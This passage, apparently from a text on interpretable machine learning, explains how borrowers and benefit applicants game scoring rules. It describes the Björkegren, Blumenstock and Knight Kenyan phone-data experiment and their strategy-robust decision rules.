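An attacker can also use a stated boundary to choose what to submit next. After learning that the income limit is $5,000, the attacker can resubmit the same case with an income of $5,001 to see whether the answer changes. A real borrower who knows the limit can similarly adjust the information the lender sees.

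### Why people can change a feature without changing the outcome

A feature can predict an outcome without causing it. Some lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a loan, because past phone use can predict repayment. A borrower who makes extra calls to raise their credit score is no more able to repay. Once many borrowers do this, the number of calls no longer predicts repayment as it did in the training data.

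Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite several cases of people gaming public programmes. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. When local officials in Colombia learned the eligibility formula for a welfare programme, the resulting manipulation was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

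Björkegren and colleagues analyse how far people will go. Suppose someone would naturally make x₀ calls a week, and a decision rule rewards each call with β. Changing behaviour takes effort, which they assume grows with the square of the change. The person then chooses the number of calls x that maximises

βx − (c/2)(x − x₀)²

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The best choice is x = x₀ + β/c, so people change a feature more when it has a large weight and is easy to alter.

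This formula suggests that short models are easier to game. The change raises the person's score by β × β/c, or β²/c. If c is 1, a person can gain one point from a single feature with a weight of 1. If ten features carry the same information, the developer could give each a weight of 0.1. The person would gain 0.01 from each feature, or 0.1 in total. The longer model loses this advantage if one action changes all ten features, as it might if they were ten ways of counting text messages.

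Automatic methods for shortening a model can make it easier to game. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with two features, one more predictive but eight times easier to change than the other. LASSO dropped the harder-to-change feature first.

Gaming doesn't always make predictions worse. Suppose a high earner normally makes 60 calls a week and a low earner makes 40. If both add 20, the gap stays the same and the lender can just raise its threshold, though both people have wasted their time. But if the low earner has more free time and adds 40 while the high earner adds 10, the low earner now makes more calls, 80 to 70. Predictions get worse because some people can game the rule more easily than others. If those people are the ones the lender wants to reach, their gaming can improve the predictions.

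### The Kenyan field experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how participants used their phones but not what they said or wrote. Kenyan financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app offered cash rewards instead.

In the first weeks of the experiment, no payment depended on people's behaviour. In later weeks, the app paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour, such as sending more texts, and the researchers used the results to estimate c for each behaviour. The table shows some of the updated estimates for the same experiment from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). The last column is 1/c, the weekly change that each estimate implies for a reward of one US cent per action.

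| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week for each cent of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| A call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

People could change texts far more easily than calls. The 2020 paper also reports that complicated features, such as how much someone's call lengths varied, were harder to manipulate than simple ones, such as average call length. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change these behaviours than someone at the 10th.

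The researchers then built decision rules that anticipate gaming. An ordinary linear model chooses weights that fit people's natural behaviour x. The strategy-robust version chooses weights that fit the behaviour people will adopt once they know the weights, by minimising the average of

[y − β₀ − β′(x + C⁻¹β)]²

Here β is the list of weights, and C⁻¹β is the change in behaviour those weights cause, as β/c was for a single feature. The resulting formula puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, so it fits the original data slightly worse but fits better once people react.

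In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) a week if it guessed that they were a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned people a standard or a strategy-robust rule, which was either secret or disclosed. People with a secret rule knew only what the app was trying to guess. People with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see how much each behaviour would earn them. One message offered 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

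Making the rules public made them easier to game. Predictive performance fell by 23% on average for the standard rules and by about 8% for the strategy-robust rules, so anticipating the gaming avoided roughly two thirds of the loss.

The rules were weak to begin with. The researchers limited them to three behaviours so that participants could follow them, and they explained only about 2% of the variation in income and less than 0.5% of the variation in intelligence-test scores, compared with 62% for a measure of overall phone activity. The percentages lost might differ for an accurate credit model.

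A borrower who needs money may also try harder than someone playing for $10, and over several months people might discover easier tricks. But participants received more help than most borrowers would, because the researchers discussed ways of changing each behaviour with them when they joined. It's therefore hard to say whether a real lender would lose more or less than 23%.

The damage also seems to depend on what the rule predicts. The 2026 appendix estimates each rule's error using the researchers' fitted model of behaviour. For income, disclosure would raise the standard rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88, while the strategy-robust rule's error would hardly change ($3.58 to $3.59). For intelligence, disclosure would raise the standard rule's error only from $4.97 to $4.99, perhaps because that rule was already so inaccurate.

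The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret, but it may not stay secret. Björkegren and colleagues note that it has become common for borrowers to manipulate their digital credit scores as they learn which behaviours raise their limits. Many companies respond by retraining their models on the new behaviour, but this took a long time to work in a simulation that the researchers chose to show how standard methods can fail.

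| Rule | Error if nobody reacts | Error once people react |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear model | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.28 | 626 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.21 | 1.96 |
| Strategy-robust | 9.16 | 1.94 |

The strategy-robust rule reached in one step a result that retraining only approached after about a thousand rounds, partly because the simulation supplied the true costs of changing each behaviour. When the researchers gave it costs that were double the true values and left out the links between behaviours, its error rose to 10.8, still far below the ordinary model's.

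### When disclosure helps the people being scored

People who learn how a score works may use that knowledge to challenge mistakes as well as to game the score. If a lender states that three late payments led to a refusal, an applicant who has never paid late can point out the error. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* lists this ability to understand and refute a decision among the main reasons for giving explanations. US law requires lenders to give a specific explanation to everyone they deny credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't remove that duty.

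People can also respond by improving the outcome itself. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a student who "games" an exam by studying and so learns the subject. Paying off a debt may likewise raise a borrower's score and make the next loan easier to repay. Their method treats every change in behaviour as manipulation and leaves out features that cause the outcome, so the Kenyan results don't measure this benefit.

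One possible remedy is to use only features that cause the outcome, so that anyone who tries to raise their score has to do something useful. Björkegren and colleagues think this is too strict as a general rule, because it treats the included features as impossible to manipulate, while people can change most behaviours with some effort or expense. A student can still cheat in the exam, and a borrower can pay off one debt with money from a lender that doesn't report its loans.

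Readable features make it easier to anticipate gaming, because a developer can ask which of them people could fake. Björkegren and colleagues tried this by surveying people about how they would respond to hypothetical rewards, which is much cheaper than paying for a field experiment. For income, the rule based on survey answers had a predicted error of $3.64 after disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule based on the full experiment. The survey therefore achieved most of the experiment's improvement for income, but it gave no benefit for intelligence. People could answer such questions because they knew what sending a text or making a call involved, whereas they couldn't have estimated the effort needed to raise an uninterpretable feature such as x12.
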